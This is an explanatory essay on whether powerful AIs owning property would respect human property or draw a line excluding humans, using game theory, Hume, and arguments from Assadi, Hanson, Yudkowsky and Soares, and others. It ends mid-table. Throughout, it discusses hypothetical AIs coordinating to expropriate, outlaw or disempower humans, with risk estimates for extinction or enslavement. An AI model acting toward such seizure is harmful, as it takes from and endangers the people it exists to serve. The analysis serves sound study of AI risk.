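# Whether AIs could protect each other's property while excluding humans

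## The argument from precedent and the objection to it

Several writers on artificial intelligence have asked what would happen to human property if AIs did nearly all the work, held assets of their own and had far more power than people, who would live on what they already owned. Some of these writers expect AIs to leave human property alone out of self-interest, because taking it would set a precedent that puts every AI's own property at risk. Critics answer that AIs could keep strict property rules among themselves and exclude humans from their protection.

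The disagreement is easier to follow with a theory of property in hand, and the relevant theory is much older than AI.

### Property as a convention

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the origin of justice and property* (1740) that ownership rests on a convention, not on a natural relation between a person and a thing. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it. With property, each person leaves the others in possession of their goods on the understanding that they will do the same. Nobody has to promise anything, and Hume gave the example of two men who row a boat together without any promise between them. The rule gains force slowly, as people learn from experience the disadvantages of breaking it.

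Biologists studying fights between animals later turned the idea into a mathematical model, the hawk-dove game. Two players want the same thing. Each can play hawk, which means fighting for it, or dove, which means giving way to a hawk and sharing with another dove. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination, Co-operation and Perceptions*, by the economists Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), uses the following payoffs, shown for the player who chooses the row.

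| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Plays hawk | −2 | 2 |
| Plays dove | 0 | 1 |

Suppose first that nothing distinguishes the players. If a fraction p of the population plays hawk, a hawk earns 2 − 4p on average and a dove earns 1 − p. These are equal when p is one third. The population settles there because hawks become more common when p is lower, since they earn more than doves, and less common when p is higher. One meeting in nine then ends in a fight, and the average payoff is two thirds.

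Now suppose that in every meeting one player already holds the prize and everyone expects holders to fight for it. A newcomer gets 0 by giving way and −2 by fighting, so the newcomer gives way. A holder who expects this gets 2 by standing firm and 1 by offering to share. Neither can gain by changing course alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, named this strategy of playing hawk as owner and dove as intruder "Bourgeois". If each player is the holder half the time, the fighting stops and the average payoff rises to 1.

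The only enforcement in this game is the resistance a taker expects to meet. Real societies add police and courts, but these don't replace expectations. The economist Roger Myerson points out in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* that a police officer's conduct may depend on how colleagues and superiors behave, so the same problem arises in a larger institution.

### Any visible difference can settle the game

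Possession can settle the contest here because both players can see who has it, even if it makes the holder no stronger and no keener to win. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) showed that a difference unrelated to strength or stakes can still settle a contest, provided both sides know which role they occupy. There are then typically two stable rules, "the holder keeps it" and its opposite, "the holder hands it over", which in theory is just as stable. They also noted that animals might use a physical feature such as skin colour as the cue, so that some individuals would usually win and others would usually lose.

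The difference between humans and AIs is of this sort. One possible rule is that whenever an AI and a human want the same thing, the AI plays hawk and the human plays dove. As before, a human who expects the AI to fight gets 0 by yielding and −2 by resisting, and an AI that expects the human to yield does best by taking everything. A rule that always favoured the human would also be stable in the bare game. But AIs would presumably be the stronger party, and Maynard Smith and Parker gave reasons to think that rules under which the stronger contestant retreats are unlikely to arise in nature.

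People do fall into such rules in the laboratory. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis had 640 subjects, mostly students in Sydney, play the game for small sums. In some sessions each player drew a red or blue card at random and kept that colour to the end. In 15 of the 16 sessions that began with the hawk-dove game, players of one colour came to take and players of the other to yield, on average by about the sixteenth of 32 rounds. When the subjects began with a version that added a third, cooperative choice, this pattern emerged in only one of eight sessions. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, likewise found clear movement towards a very unequal outcome when they drew the two players from separate populations, and none when everyone belonged to a single population.

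Players do not always coordinate by label, though. In *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020) randomly reassigned players' colours every round, and only one of 15 groups settled into a clear pattern. When one player was given possession of the prize instead, players coordinated far better, and always in the holder's favour. This experiment differs from the Sydney one in several ways, so the contrast proves little by itself, but the lasting label in the Sydney sessions is closer to the case of humans and AIs, who would not swap labels between rounds. On the other hand, humans would start out in possession of what they own, and possession worked better than colour in Fabbri and colleagues' experiment.

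A rule based on colour gives no guidance when two players of the same colour meet. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis examined such meetings in the Sydney sessions where a colour rule had formed, using the last rounds of a second game that included the cooperative choice. Members of the winning colour fought each other in 51% of their meetings, while members of the losing colour cooperated with each other in 90% of theirs. So a rule that AIs beat humans would not, on its own, give AIs any secure property, because they would need a second rule for dealings among themselves.

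Myerson (2024), in *Focal Coordination and Language in Human Evolution*, describes a discriminating norm, a property rule that protects the members of one class and leaves everyone else unprotected. The dividing line is the observable difference that separates the classes. In Myerson's example, a community has a high rank and a low rank. Low-ranked members always defer to high-ranked ones, and between two high-ranked members, the one with the longer connection to the prize keeps it. Myerson counts norms of this kind as self-enforcing so long as everyone understands them. However, a low-ranked individual in the example can earn high rank through acts of valour, and humans could not become AIs in that way.

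Those who always lose under a rule may stop cooperating with it, a possibility that Fabbri and colleagues mention and that the biologist Alan Grafen called the "desperado effect". This effect would limit a discriminating norm only to the extent that the losers could still do damage, and humans might not be able to damage AIs that are much more powerful than they are.

### Focal points

"Everyone keeps what they hold" and "AIs keep what they hold and humans keep nothing" are both equilibria of the game, so the game alone doesn't determine which rule a society will end up with. That depends on what the parties expect of each other.

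Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, gave the standard account of how such expectations form. He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if they had not agreed on a place or time and could not communicate. A majority of his respondents, most of them probably from around New Haven, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These answers are focal points, outcomes that parties settle on because each expects the others to find them obvious. Schelling's list of clues that can make an outcome obvious includes "precedent" and "who the parties are". Each side in the dispute about AI and property relies on one of these two clues.

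A focal point works only by changing what people expect each other to do. In an example of Myerson's, players sitting in a circle win money only if they all write down the same name, and a stranger walks in and puts a crown on one player's head. The crown changes no payoff, but everyone may now write that player's name. If the rules instead paid each player for every mention of their own name, the players would write their own names and ignore the crown. A focal point can help parties settle on one of several equilibria, but it cannot make them act against their interests. An old legal tradition would therefore protect human owners only if it were in each AI's interest to respect it, given what the other AIs do.

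### The two positions

The precedent argument is the claim that this condition would hold. In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, the blogger guive treats secure property as a focal point on which AIs with their own assets would come to depend. If a coalition of AIs expropriated humans, taking their property without consent or fair payment, whether by force or by changing the law, each AI would have to wonder whether it might be next. As this worry spread, work and investment would fall, so even an AI that kept all its property would find less to buy. The argument doesn't require AIs to like humans or need anything from them, and guive applies it even to humans who are "pure rentiers", living entirely on the income from their assets. The economist Robin Hanson made a related point in 2009 on the blog Overcoming Bias, arguing that humans could prosper among far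 more capable robots if the same law kept the peace among the robots and between robots and humans.

The objection is that AIs could take from humans without casting doubt on their obligations to each other. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a farmer taking eggs from a hen, which leads nobody to conclude that the farmer steals from other people. An AI could be equally reliable towards AIs and ruthless towards humans, and other AIs could know this, perhaps by inspecting it. Mutual transparency is the ability of agents to examine each other's code or internal workings and so predict what the other will do. Game theorists have studied an idealised version, called program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read one another. Humans have no comparable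 way to take part, so they would be opaque parties, agents whose future conduct others cannot verify by inspection. AIs that could predict each other's conduct without guesswork would have little reason to extend their property rule to humans.

The two sides agree more than this suggests. Guive lists "property rights only for AIs" and property rights only for entities with superhuman skill at coordination as rival focal points, and grants that the precedent argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they gain by switching to such a rule.

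As a rough illustration of that condition, suppose the AIs seized human assets worth a tenth of their own and divided them in proportion to their wealth. Each AI's holdings would grow by 10%, but it would lose on average if the seizure also raised its chance of later losing everything from zero to more than about 9%. If human assets were worth only a hundredth of AI wealth, a rise to about 1% would be enough. The fall in investment would lower these thresholds further. Human owners are therefore safer, other things equal, when they own a small part of a large economy, because the AIs would gain too little to justify much risk. But this protects them only if expropriation adds some risk, and the objection is that a clear line between humans and AIs would keep the added risk close to zero.

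### The setting

The answer to this dispute depends on what is assumed. This section assumes that there are many AIs and that none is stronger than the rest combined, so an AI that robs another has reason to fear the others' response. It also assumes that human labour no longer has any economic use, which rules out trade with human workers as a separate reason for peace. Humans still own land, shares and other assets under a legal system that the AIs have inherited and could change.

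A single dominant AI would not have to worry about setting a precedent, because it would have no peers to frighten and no need of their investment. guive accepts this exception. *If Anyone Builds It* counts any amount of powerful machinery as one AI if it does not seriously compete with itself, so a million copies working towards one end would be one AI. The same page describes ways that a world of many AIs could reach that state. One AI might overtake its competitors after a breakthrough, or several might build a joint successor to represent their combined goals, or merge their minds to avoid losses from competing.

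How likely this is remains in dispute, and the supplement describes it as a hard call. In January 2026 guive gave a 5–10% chance to a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips. Such an explosion could let one system become far more capable than the rest. A higher probability would make the precedent argument less reassuring, but the argument could still hold in a world where many AIs remain.

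Humans could also lose their property without any norm that discriminates against them. They might be tricked into signing ruinous contracts, which could take their houses while the rule against theft stays in place. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that humans would be unable to tell which proposals cheat them. They might also lose property to general taxes. If all landowners pay the same yearly levy, people without wages may have to sell their land to meet it, even though AI landowners pay at the same rate. A levy on buildings with breathable air, by contrast, would formally apply to every owner but fall almost entirely on humans, so it would in effect be a form of exclusion. The precedent argument concerns exclusion, so even if it is sound, it offers little protection against bad bargains or general taxes.

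Three empirical disagreements remain. The first is whether AIs could verify each other well enough to rely on the result, and whether humans would lack an adequate substitute. The second is whether AIs that saw humans lose everything would come to fear for their own holdings. The third is whether the line between humans and AIs would stay clear and stable, or whether a society that had drawn it would later draw others that excluded some AIs.

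## The case that one law for everyone protects human owners

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson responded to a group of experts who had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought it mattered more that robots and humans share a law acceptable to both. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would want a place where they could earn a good income with their skills, buy what they liked cheaply, and have little reason to fear theft or violence. Someone choosing a country to retire in would care less about income but just as much about prices and safety. Few would choose by comparing survey answers about the inhabitants' values.

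Humans would be in the retiree's position once robots became vastly more capable than people. They would have little to sell, so their safety would depend on whether the robots respected human property. If the robots did, Hanson expected human "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place in a very rich economy. His forecast depends on the robots keeping the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves.

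The objection to the precedent argument is that AIs would have no reason to respect human property. Hanson gave some reasons in a follow-up on Overcoming Bias, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, by asking why working people today don't rob or kill retirees. They could easily do so if they all agreed, but agreement is hard to reach, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. A society that had done it once could also do it again more easily, which would give everyone else something to fear. A group that is well integrated into society is also harder to attack. Its members would hear of the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest other victims instead. Getting rid of them would also disrupt the affairs of everyone who dealt with them.

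Hanson had drawn practical advice from this in a 1994 essay about uploads, which are computer emulations of human minds. He wrote that people should let uploads live and work among them, and lend and sell to them through ordinary institutions. They should not banish uploads to separate territories, tax them especially heavily or treat them as property. His Overcoming Bias post *Seek Peace, Not Values* extends the advice to robots and other powerful strangers, and recommends making the difference between "them" and "us" less prominent than others, so that many alliances include members of both groups.

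The comparison with retirees is only partly convincing, because working people expect to grow old and many have retired parents, whereas no AI would expect to become human. But stealing from humans, like stealing from retirees, would be difficult to organise and would cause disruption. Both the difficulty and the disruption depend on how closely the lives of humans and AIs are connected, and Hanson's conclusion assumes that robots stay well integrated and gain power gradually and peacefully.

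### Giving AIs something to lose

Guive Assadi, who blogs as guive, turned this line of thought into a proposal that the law should let AIs own property. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Assadi said that AIs should be free to refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and hold land, shares or bonds. The proposal covers only AIs with fairly consistent goals, and Assadi did not think the models of the time qualified. Humans would no longer own these AIs, but they could own anything else, including the companies that make AIs and the data centres that run them.

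An AI with savings could lose all of them if the legal order collapses, so it has more reason to preserve that order than an AI that can own nothing and has little to lose. Assadi applies this even to an AI that wants only paperclips. Such an AI could work, invest and spend its income on paperclips, and it would weigh the paperclips it could buy against those it might gain from a risky revolt. The reasoning fails for an AI that wants to harm people as an end in itself.

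Filan asked why anyone would pay to build an AI that could then keep its wages. Assadi answered that companies would try to train AIs that chose to hand over much of their income, and that this would reward progress in alignment, the effort to give AIs the goals their makers intend. Alternatively, the law could give the maker a share of the AI's earnings. Filan replied that a company able to make an AI that generous could probably also make it safe, so property rights would add little protection. Assadi agreed, on the condition that alignment was certain to last. But AIs' values may drift over many generations, and property law would then have to provide the protection that alignment had provided.

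In this argument, AIs would protect human property for the sake of their dealings with each other, so humans would not have to be useful. Assadi told Filan that taking human property might damage capital markets in general, and AIs would depend on those markets to lend money and buy shares.

AIs would not need human instincts about ownership either. Assadi's essay cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found that hunter-gatherer bands virtually oblige hunters to give their kills to the group. Bands ridiculed, shunned and sometimes killed hunters who refused. Assadi argues that strong property rights are therefore not part of human nature, and that large societies have them because they solve coordination problems. This is a good reason to think that AIs would adopt property rules, but it gives little indication of whom the rules would cover, since a rule adopted for its usefulness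 need only cover those whose inclusion is useful.

### Alaska and War Communism

Assadi uses Alaska to argue that fear of precedent already restrains people. Alaska's wealth is roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could seize it by amending the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights after such a seizure.

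Assadi acknowledged to Filan that the example is a thought experiment, and other explanations fit it as well. Alaska's wealth, divided equally among all other Americans, would give each of them only about $3,000. Filan pointed out that Alaskans own guns and would put up some fight, and that other Americans are in much the same position as Alaskans. Humans who produced nothing would be in a different position from AIs that did all the work.

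Assadi's historical evidence comes from Soviet Russia. Under War Communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and banned private trade. In the interview, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, but gave no starting year. These figures can be compared with the national accounts in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, which the economic historians Markevich and Harrison (2011) reconstructed for the territory that later became the Soviet Union.

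| Fall in output | Assadi's figure | 1913 to 1920 | 1917 to 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | 80% (heavy industry) | 83% | 76% |
| All industry | 80% | 75% | 66% |
| Agriculture | 40% (grain harvest) | 50% | 37% |
| National income | not given | 58% | 49% |

Assadi's numbers are about right, although the choice of starting year matters. Nearly a third of the fall in large-scale industry between 1913 and 1920 happened during the First World War, before the Bolsheviks took power in late 1917. National income still roughly halved in the next three years.

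Markevich and Harrison conclude that confiscation did more damage than the civil war Russia was fighting in the same years. The decline was concentrated in the sectors that the state nationalised, and about half of the total fall in large-scale industry came in 1918. The state took whatever peasants grew beyond their own needs, so they had no reason to grow more. Recovery began in 1922, after the government allowed markets and small private businesses again.

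This is strong evidence that mass confiscation can ruin an economy, but the Bolsheviks took from people who were running factories and growing food. A peasant who expects to lose this year's surplus will plant less next year, even if nobody else feels threatened. Humans living on rents and dividends would have no work to withdraw. If AIs robbed them, output would fall only if AIs became afraid for their own property. The Soviet figures can't show how large that effect would be, because the Bolsheviks confiscated so widely that most producers had already lost property or had good reason to expect they would.

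### Three other ways to divide property

Assadi considers three rules that AIs might prefer to a property system shared with humans: property for one superintelligent AI, property for those with superhuman ability to coordinate, and property for AIs as such.

Assadi accepts that the precedent argument fails if a single AI comes to dominate, but tries to show that this is unlikely. In a model developed by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether AIs can improve their own software at an accelerating rate depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips do more research, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

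Assadi thinks it about 50% likely that r has been above 1 in recent AI research, though the essay calls the data extremely noisy. But that progress also drew on growing supplies of chips and data. A software explosion would happen too fast for new chips to arrive, and the AIs would have to generate their own data. That is possible for chess, but discovering new facts about geography requires observing the outside world. For these reasons Assadi lowers the chance of an explosion to the 5–10% mentioned earlier. This is a personal estimate from January 2026, and someone who thought AIs could get around the shortage of chips and data would put it higher.

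One objection is that AIs able to act together almost perfectly would have no use for property rights, which exist largely to solve coordination problems. Assadi replies that even fully rational parties can fail to agree, because they may be unable to reveal their strength without giving away an advantage, or to bind themselves to keep a promise later. AIs will probably coordinate better than humans do, but Assadi doubts that sharing code would remove these obstacles altogether.

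AIs might still be so much better at coordinating that they left humans out, much as humans leave out animals. Assadi borrows an answer from the researcher Katja Grace, who argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, for example, if people could explain the job and the pay to them. Unlike ants, humans can already understand offers and contracts. When Filan objected that AIs might use economic arrangements that no human could follow, Assadi replied that this happens today. A man selling ice cream on a beach probably doesn't understand Amazon's legal structure or its internal software, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. Taking part in the simpler arrangements he does understand is enough to keep him safe.

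The example shows that a large difference in sophistication doesn't by itself end property rights. But the state that protects the ice cream seller from Amazon is stronger than either of them, and other humans run both the state and Amazon. In the world under discussion, AIs would be the companies and could also change the law. Assadi adds the qualification that both parties must have started out in the same system of property rights.

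He also has a reply that doesn't depend on the ice cream seller. If AIs differed widely in their ability to coordinate, a rule that protected only the best coordinators would exclude many AIs along with humans, and those AIs would have reason to oppose it.

That reply fails against a rule that protects property for AIs as such, since the rule would cover every AI. Assadi argues instead that the boundary between humans and AIs is only one of many possible dividing lines. Most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and wars seldom end in extermination. Future conflicts could just as well set one mixed coalition of humans and AIs against another, or AIs against AIs. The boundary between humans and AIs would become much more prominent if humans kept AIs as slaves, because AIs would then share a grievance. Assadi points to historical slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people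 as a further reason to give AIs rights.

This is the weakest of the three replies. It shows that conflict between humans and AIs is not inevitable, but not that AIs would reject a proposed rule excluding humans or that such a rule would break down once adopted. Evidence about wars of extermination is also of limited use, because AIs could take human property by passing a law and leave the owners alive.

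### How much risk would remain

Asked by Filan, Assadi settled on a 5–10% chance of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement if the world followed Assadi's advice. Assadi thought the risk might be twice as high without property rights for AIs, and attributed much of the remaining risk to the possibility that one AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, would quickly outgrow the rest of the world economy and no longer depend on it.

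These numbers do not measure how safe human property would be. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, because they will earn more and invest what they earn. He also expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose their property in them. Humans could lose a great deal in these ways without the catastrophe Filan asked about.

### Protection through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, make a similar proposal for a different reason. They also want AIs to have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, but they argue that these rights protect humans by making trade with humans more valuable than fighting them.

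The argument begins with a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. A treaty not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

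Contract rights also let the two sides make small trades that courts can enforce, each worth 3 to each side. Trade can go on indefinitely, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from an attack. The game then looks like this, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other side attacks | Other side keeps trading |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
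| Keeps trading | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000 each |

Each side now does best to trade if it expects trade, but still does best to attack if it expects an attack, so peace also depends on what each side expects. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting AIs rights would also help shape those expectations by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

The paper stresses that its numbers are only illustrative. It also leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and says that including it would generally just raise the number of trades required. That is true only if the players are very patient. If the value of each trade is discounted by more than 0.06% relative to the one before, all future trades together are worth less than 5,000, and attacking remains the better choice against a side that keeps trading.

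The model also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could remain true even if AIs became better at every task, because humans could still have a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning that they would give up less than AIs would by doing them. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of legal work, so she is better off paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computing power might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable.

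This works only if human workers don't use up whatever the AIs are short of. If the AIs were short of energy, they would do the work themselves, since humans would need more energy to do the same job. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would then have a strong incentive to take over power production and let humans starve. More generally, they say their proposal provides no safety once humans have nothing to offer. AIs might still want to buy resources that humans own, but that reason for peace would end once they had bought them.

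The precedent argument is meant to hold even when human labour is no longer needed. Assadi names the need for human labour as one of two main differences between the proposals. The other is that Salib and Goldstein treat the alignment of AIs as fixed, whereas Assadi expects property rights to improve it. Salib and Goldstein's model also differs in setting humans on one side against AIs on the other, so it does not cover whether taking from humans would damage trust among AIs. Their argument does help explain how AIs might come to share a legal system with humans while human work is still worth paying for.

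### The need for gradual integration

Assadi's argument depends mainly on AIs gradually entering the human system of property. He expects this because AIs' abilities are uneven. In January 2026, he noted, the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but still had trouble booking a flight. Such examples date quickly, but the argument requires only a fairly long period in which AIs are useful enough to earn money and still have reason to work with people. During that period they would acquire assets under human law. By the time human labour became worthless, Assadi writes, AIs would be "stuck with" a property system that descends from human society.

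Assadi thinks expropriation is more likely in the opposite case, where a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs suddenly encounters humans, and supports this with a reading of colonial history.

Gradual progress in AI would not by itself bring about this integration. As Salib and Goldstein point out, AIs cannot make enforceable contracts under current law, and their owners can take whatever they earn. If the law stayed that way, AIs could become very powerful without owning anything under human law. They might then set up their own property rules, in which humans would have no established place.

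Even successful integration would not guarantee protection for human owners. If humans and AIs held shares in the same companies, recorded in the same register, a new law could still cancel every share held by a human and leave the AIs' shares untouched. Integration would make such a law more damaging to AIs, because their contracts and loans would involve human owners and some AIs might lose partners or customers. How much more damaging would depend on how many of these ties remained once humans no longer worked.

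The AIs would also have to restrain each other. Filan worried that a taboo on theft is hard to restore after someone has broken it, and imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of starting to expropriate humans. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39%. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system. If no AI is stronger than the rest combined, the others could stop a thief, but they would do so only if they thought a theft from humans threatened them enough to be worth stopping.

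Filan's main objection is that taking humans' property might not threaten AIs' property at all. Property rights are valuable because they let productive agents cooperate and give them a reason to invest. Humans who did no useful work would contribute to neither, so AIs could exclude them and keep property rights for everyone still productive, without giving working AIs any obvious reason to feel threatened.

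Assadi answered that AIs may stop being useful too. Newer models could make an older one obsolete while it still held the savings from its working life, putting it in the same position as the humans. AIs that foresaw this would not want a rule that the unproductive can lose everything. Assadi added that if AIs could avoid obsolescence through upgrades, humans might be upgraded as well. Filan thought that would be harder, because engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, but Assadi's proposal does not depend on upgrading humans.

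The argument works if AIs conclude that humans lost their property because they were idle, since an AI that expects to be idle one day would then have good reason to object. If AIs conclude instead that humans lost it because they were human, an obsolete AI could expect to keep its savings.

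## The case that AIs could draw the line at humans

Hume doubted that property rules would protect everyone able to own things. In *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined a species of rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist, even under the worst provocation, or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought people would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but nothing as a matter of justice. The creatures would have to give up whatever people wanted, and human permission would be "the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

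This follows from Hume's view that rules of justice exist only because they are useful. He supported it by changing one circumstance at a time. People would not need property if nature supplied everything in abundance, or if they cared about strangers as much as about themselves. After a shipwreck or in a famine, people set the rules aside to survive. In the case of the weak creatures, goods are as scarce and people as selfish as usual, and only the balance of power has changed. The strong gain nothing by restraining themselves, because they lose nothing by breaking the rules.

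Hume's creatures can reason, so they could presumably understand an offer or a contract. Assadi's reply about ants is that humans differ from animals because they can understand such things. This would not have reassured Hume, because on his account creatures need some way to punish those who break a contract with them.

However, Hume assumed that using power over the creatures never causes the strong any inconvenience. According to the precedent argument, AIs that used their power over humans would face trouble from other AIs. Hume's passage shows what follows if there is no such trouble, but gives no reason to think it wouldn't arise.

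Hume's real examples are less clear-cut than his imaginary one. He thought animals were plainly in the position of the weak creatures. He wrote that Europeans had been "tempted" to imagine themselves as superior to Native Americans as humans are to animals, and had thrown off all restraints of justice in dealing with them. He also observed that in many nations women could own nothing. Men were strong enough to maintain this if they united, but women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" through their influence on individual men. So a class strong enough to exclude another can still fail to do so if its members have separate ties to the people outside. Hanson's advice to form alliances that mix humans with AIs relies on the same effect.

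Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, points out that Hume did not regard duties of humanity, such as a father's duty to care for his children, as weaker than duties of justice. But duties of humanity come from natural feelings such as sympathy, so AIs without such feelings towards humans would have no duty, in Hume's sense, to treat them gently.

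### Two AIs, a hen and a city of mice

Yudkowsky and Soares apply similar reasoning to AI in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They describe two AIs that agree to leave each other's things alone unless they first negotiate a trade that benefits both. This agreement gives each AI what it wants from a property system, since neither has to guard against the other. The AIs do not need to add a clause saying that most of the Earth's resources belong to humans. If humans could offer little resistance, that clause would deprive both AIs of a great deal without making either safer.

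The earlier comparison with a farmer who takes eggs from a hen convincingly answers the worry that an AI that stole from humans would get a reputation as a thief. But hens have never legally owned eggs, so the farmer changes no law and breaks no promise by taking them. Humans would start out as legal owners under the same system as the AIs. An AI that watched other AIs cancel humans' property rights would learn something about how easily they cancel rights, even if it learned nothing about their honesty towards AIs.

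*If Anyone Builds It* also describes respect for human ownership as a "joint hallucination" in which slow and stupid primates supposedly control almost everything on Earth. This assumes that humans still own nearly everything when AIs become powerful, so AIs would have the most to gain from excluding them. If AIs already owned most of the world's wealth, as Assadi expects them to eventually, they would have less to gain.

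Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is a city whose founders give most of the property and all the big decisions to ordinary mice. The mice decide by running over a board with options written on it. The law requires the human residents to obey these decisions and use the mice's property for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humans would end up with almost all the real power. They cannot say when this would happen or what the new government would look like, but they think the arrangement is too far out of balance to last.

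That prediction is surely right about the mice. But the mice govern the city as well as owning most of it, which is more extreme than the arrangement the precedent argument defends. Human owners could live comfortably on a small part of a large economy without telling any AI what to do. A closer comparison would be a city where the mice owned one building, under the same law that protected every human's building. The humans would have less to gain by taking it and might leave it alone for a long time. Still, they could pass a law that applied only to mice, and it is hard to imagine that any human owner would worry about their own building as a result.

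Some critics go further and expect that no form of human property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, mentions this view and sets it aside. These critics point out that ownership consists of entries in government databases and means little unless someone powerful enforces it. AIs might recognise each other's claims for the same reason that countries follow international law, which is that doing so is often less destructive than war, but humans would not be parties to the AIs' agreement.

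Power alone does not fully explain why AIs would protect each other's property but not that of humans. If the strong simply take from the weak, strong AIs should also take from weak ones, and the AIs would have no secure property either. The critics need a reason to expect AIs to take only from humans.

### Enough force and a usable marker

Such a reason came up in a LessWrong discussion under *The Problem*, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, posted the piece there in 2025, a month before their book came out.

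One commenter argued that property systems are so common because theft and murder destroy much more than the thief or murderer gains. The commenter accepted that AIs could have a system that excluded humans and treated them like farm animals, but thought it would be very hard to reach from the present system in small steps. The commenter thought AIs would more likely try to include as many participants as possible, as with Bitcoin.

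Another commenter replied that groups that can coordinate have often taken the property and labour of weaker minorities, as in American slavery. If anyone may rob anyone, nearly everyone loses, because people spend more on protection than they gain from theft. But a group whose members may rob outsiders and not each other may well gain, and the arrangement can last for generations. The commenter said this requires enough force and a marker that lets the group's members act together against others without turning on each other.

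Force is not enough to draw the line at humans. Suppose 100 AIs agree to rob whoever is weakest. They rob the humans first, but then one of the AIs is the weakest, and the same agreement allows the rest to rob it. An AI near the bottom could foresee this and would refuse to join. If the AIs agree to rob only humans, the weakest AI has no such reason to refuse, as long as it believes the others will stop there. The marker therefore has to identify the victims and also give each AI reason to believe it will not become one later.

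The first commenter answered that it is hard to predict who will coordinate with whom. Germans and English people are barely different, yet they fought each other and sought allies among more distant foreigners. This is a fair reason not to assume that AIs will form a single camp just because they are all AIs, but it doesn't show that a rule excluding humans would be unstable if AIs adopted it.

### How a meaningless label can divide a society

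Such a rule can arise without anyone planning it, even between groups of equal strength. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates a society in which agents meet in pairs to divide a piece of property. Each agent demands 30%, 50% or 70% of it. If the two demands total 100% or less, both agents get what they demanded, and otherwise both get nothing. The table gives the row player's share first.

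| | Other demands 70 | Other demands 50 | Other demands 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands 70 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
| Demands 50 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 30 |
| Demands 30 | 30, 70 | 30, 50 | 30, 30 |

There are three equilibria in which each player makes a definite demand. Both can demand 50, or either one can demand 70 while the other demands 30.

Each agent remembers what its most recent opponents demanded, expects the next opponent to behave like them, and makes the demand that would earn the most on average, without working out these equilibria. Occasionally it makes a random demand instead.

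Suppose an agent remembers 20 encounters. Demanding 30 always earns 30. Demanding 50 fails against anyone who demands 70, and demanding 70 succeeds only against someone who demands 30. If at least 12 of the 20 opponents demanded 70, the agent does best by demanding 30, whatever the others did. If at least 15 demanded 30, it does best by demanding 70. An agent therefore becomes submissive after meeting mostly aggressive opponents and aggressive after meeting mostly submissive ones.

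When nothing distinguishes the agents, the only settled norm is that everyone demands half. The agents can also spend a very long time in conflict, with some demanding 70 percent and others 30. In one such run, the average share was only about a quarter of the property, because the agents' combined demands often came to more or less than the whole.

Axtell and colleagues then gave each agent a visible tag, dark or light, that was unrelated to its abilities. Agents kept separate memories of dark and light opponents, and used the one that matched their current opponent. Each of the 50 dark and 50 light agents had a memory of 20 encounters and chose at random 20% of the time. Four runs from different random starting points ended in four different states.

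| Periods | Among dark agents | Among light agents | Between dark and light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Equal shares | Equal shares | Equal shares |
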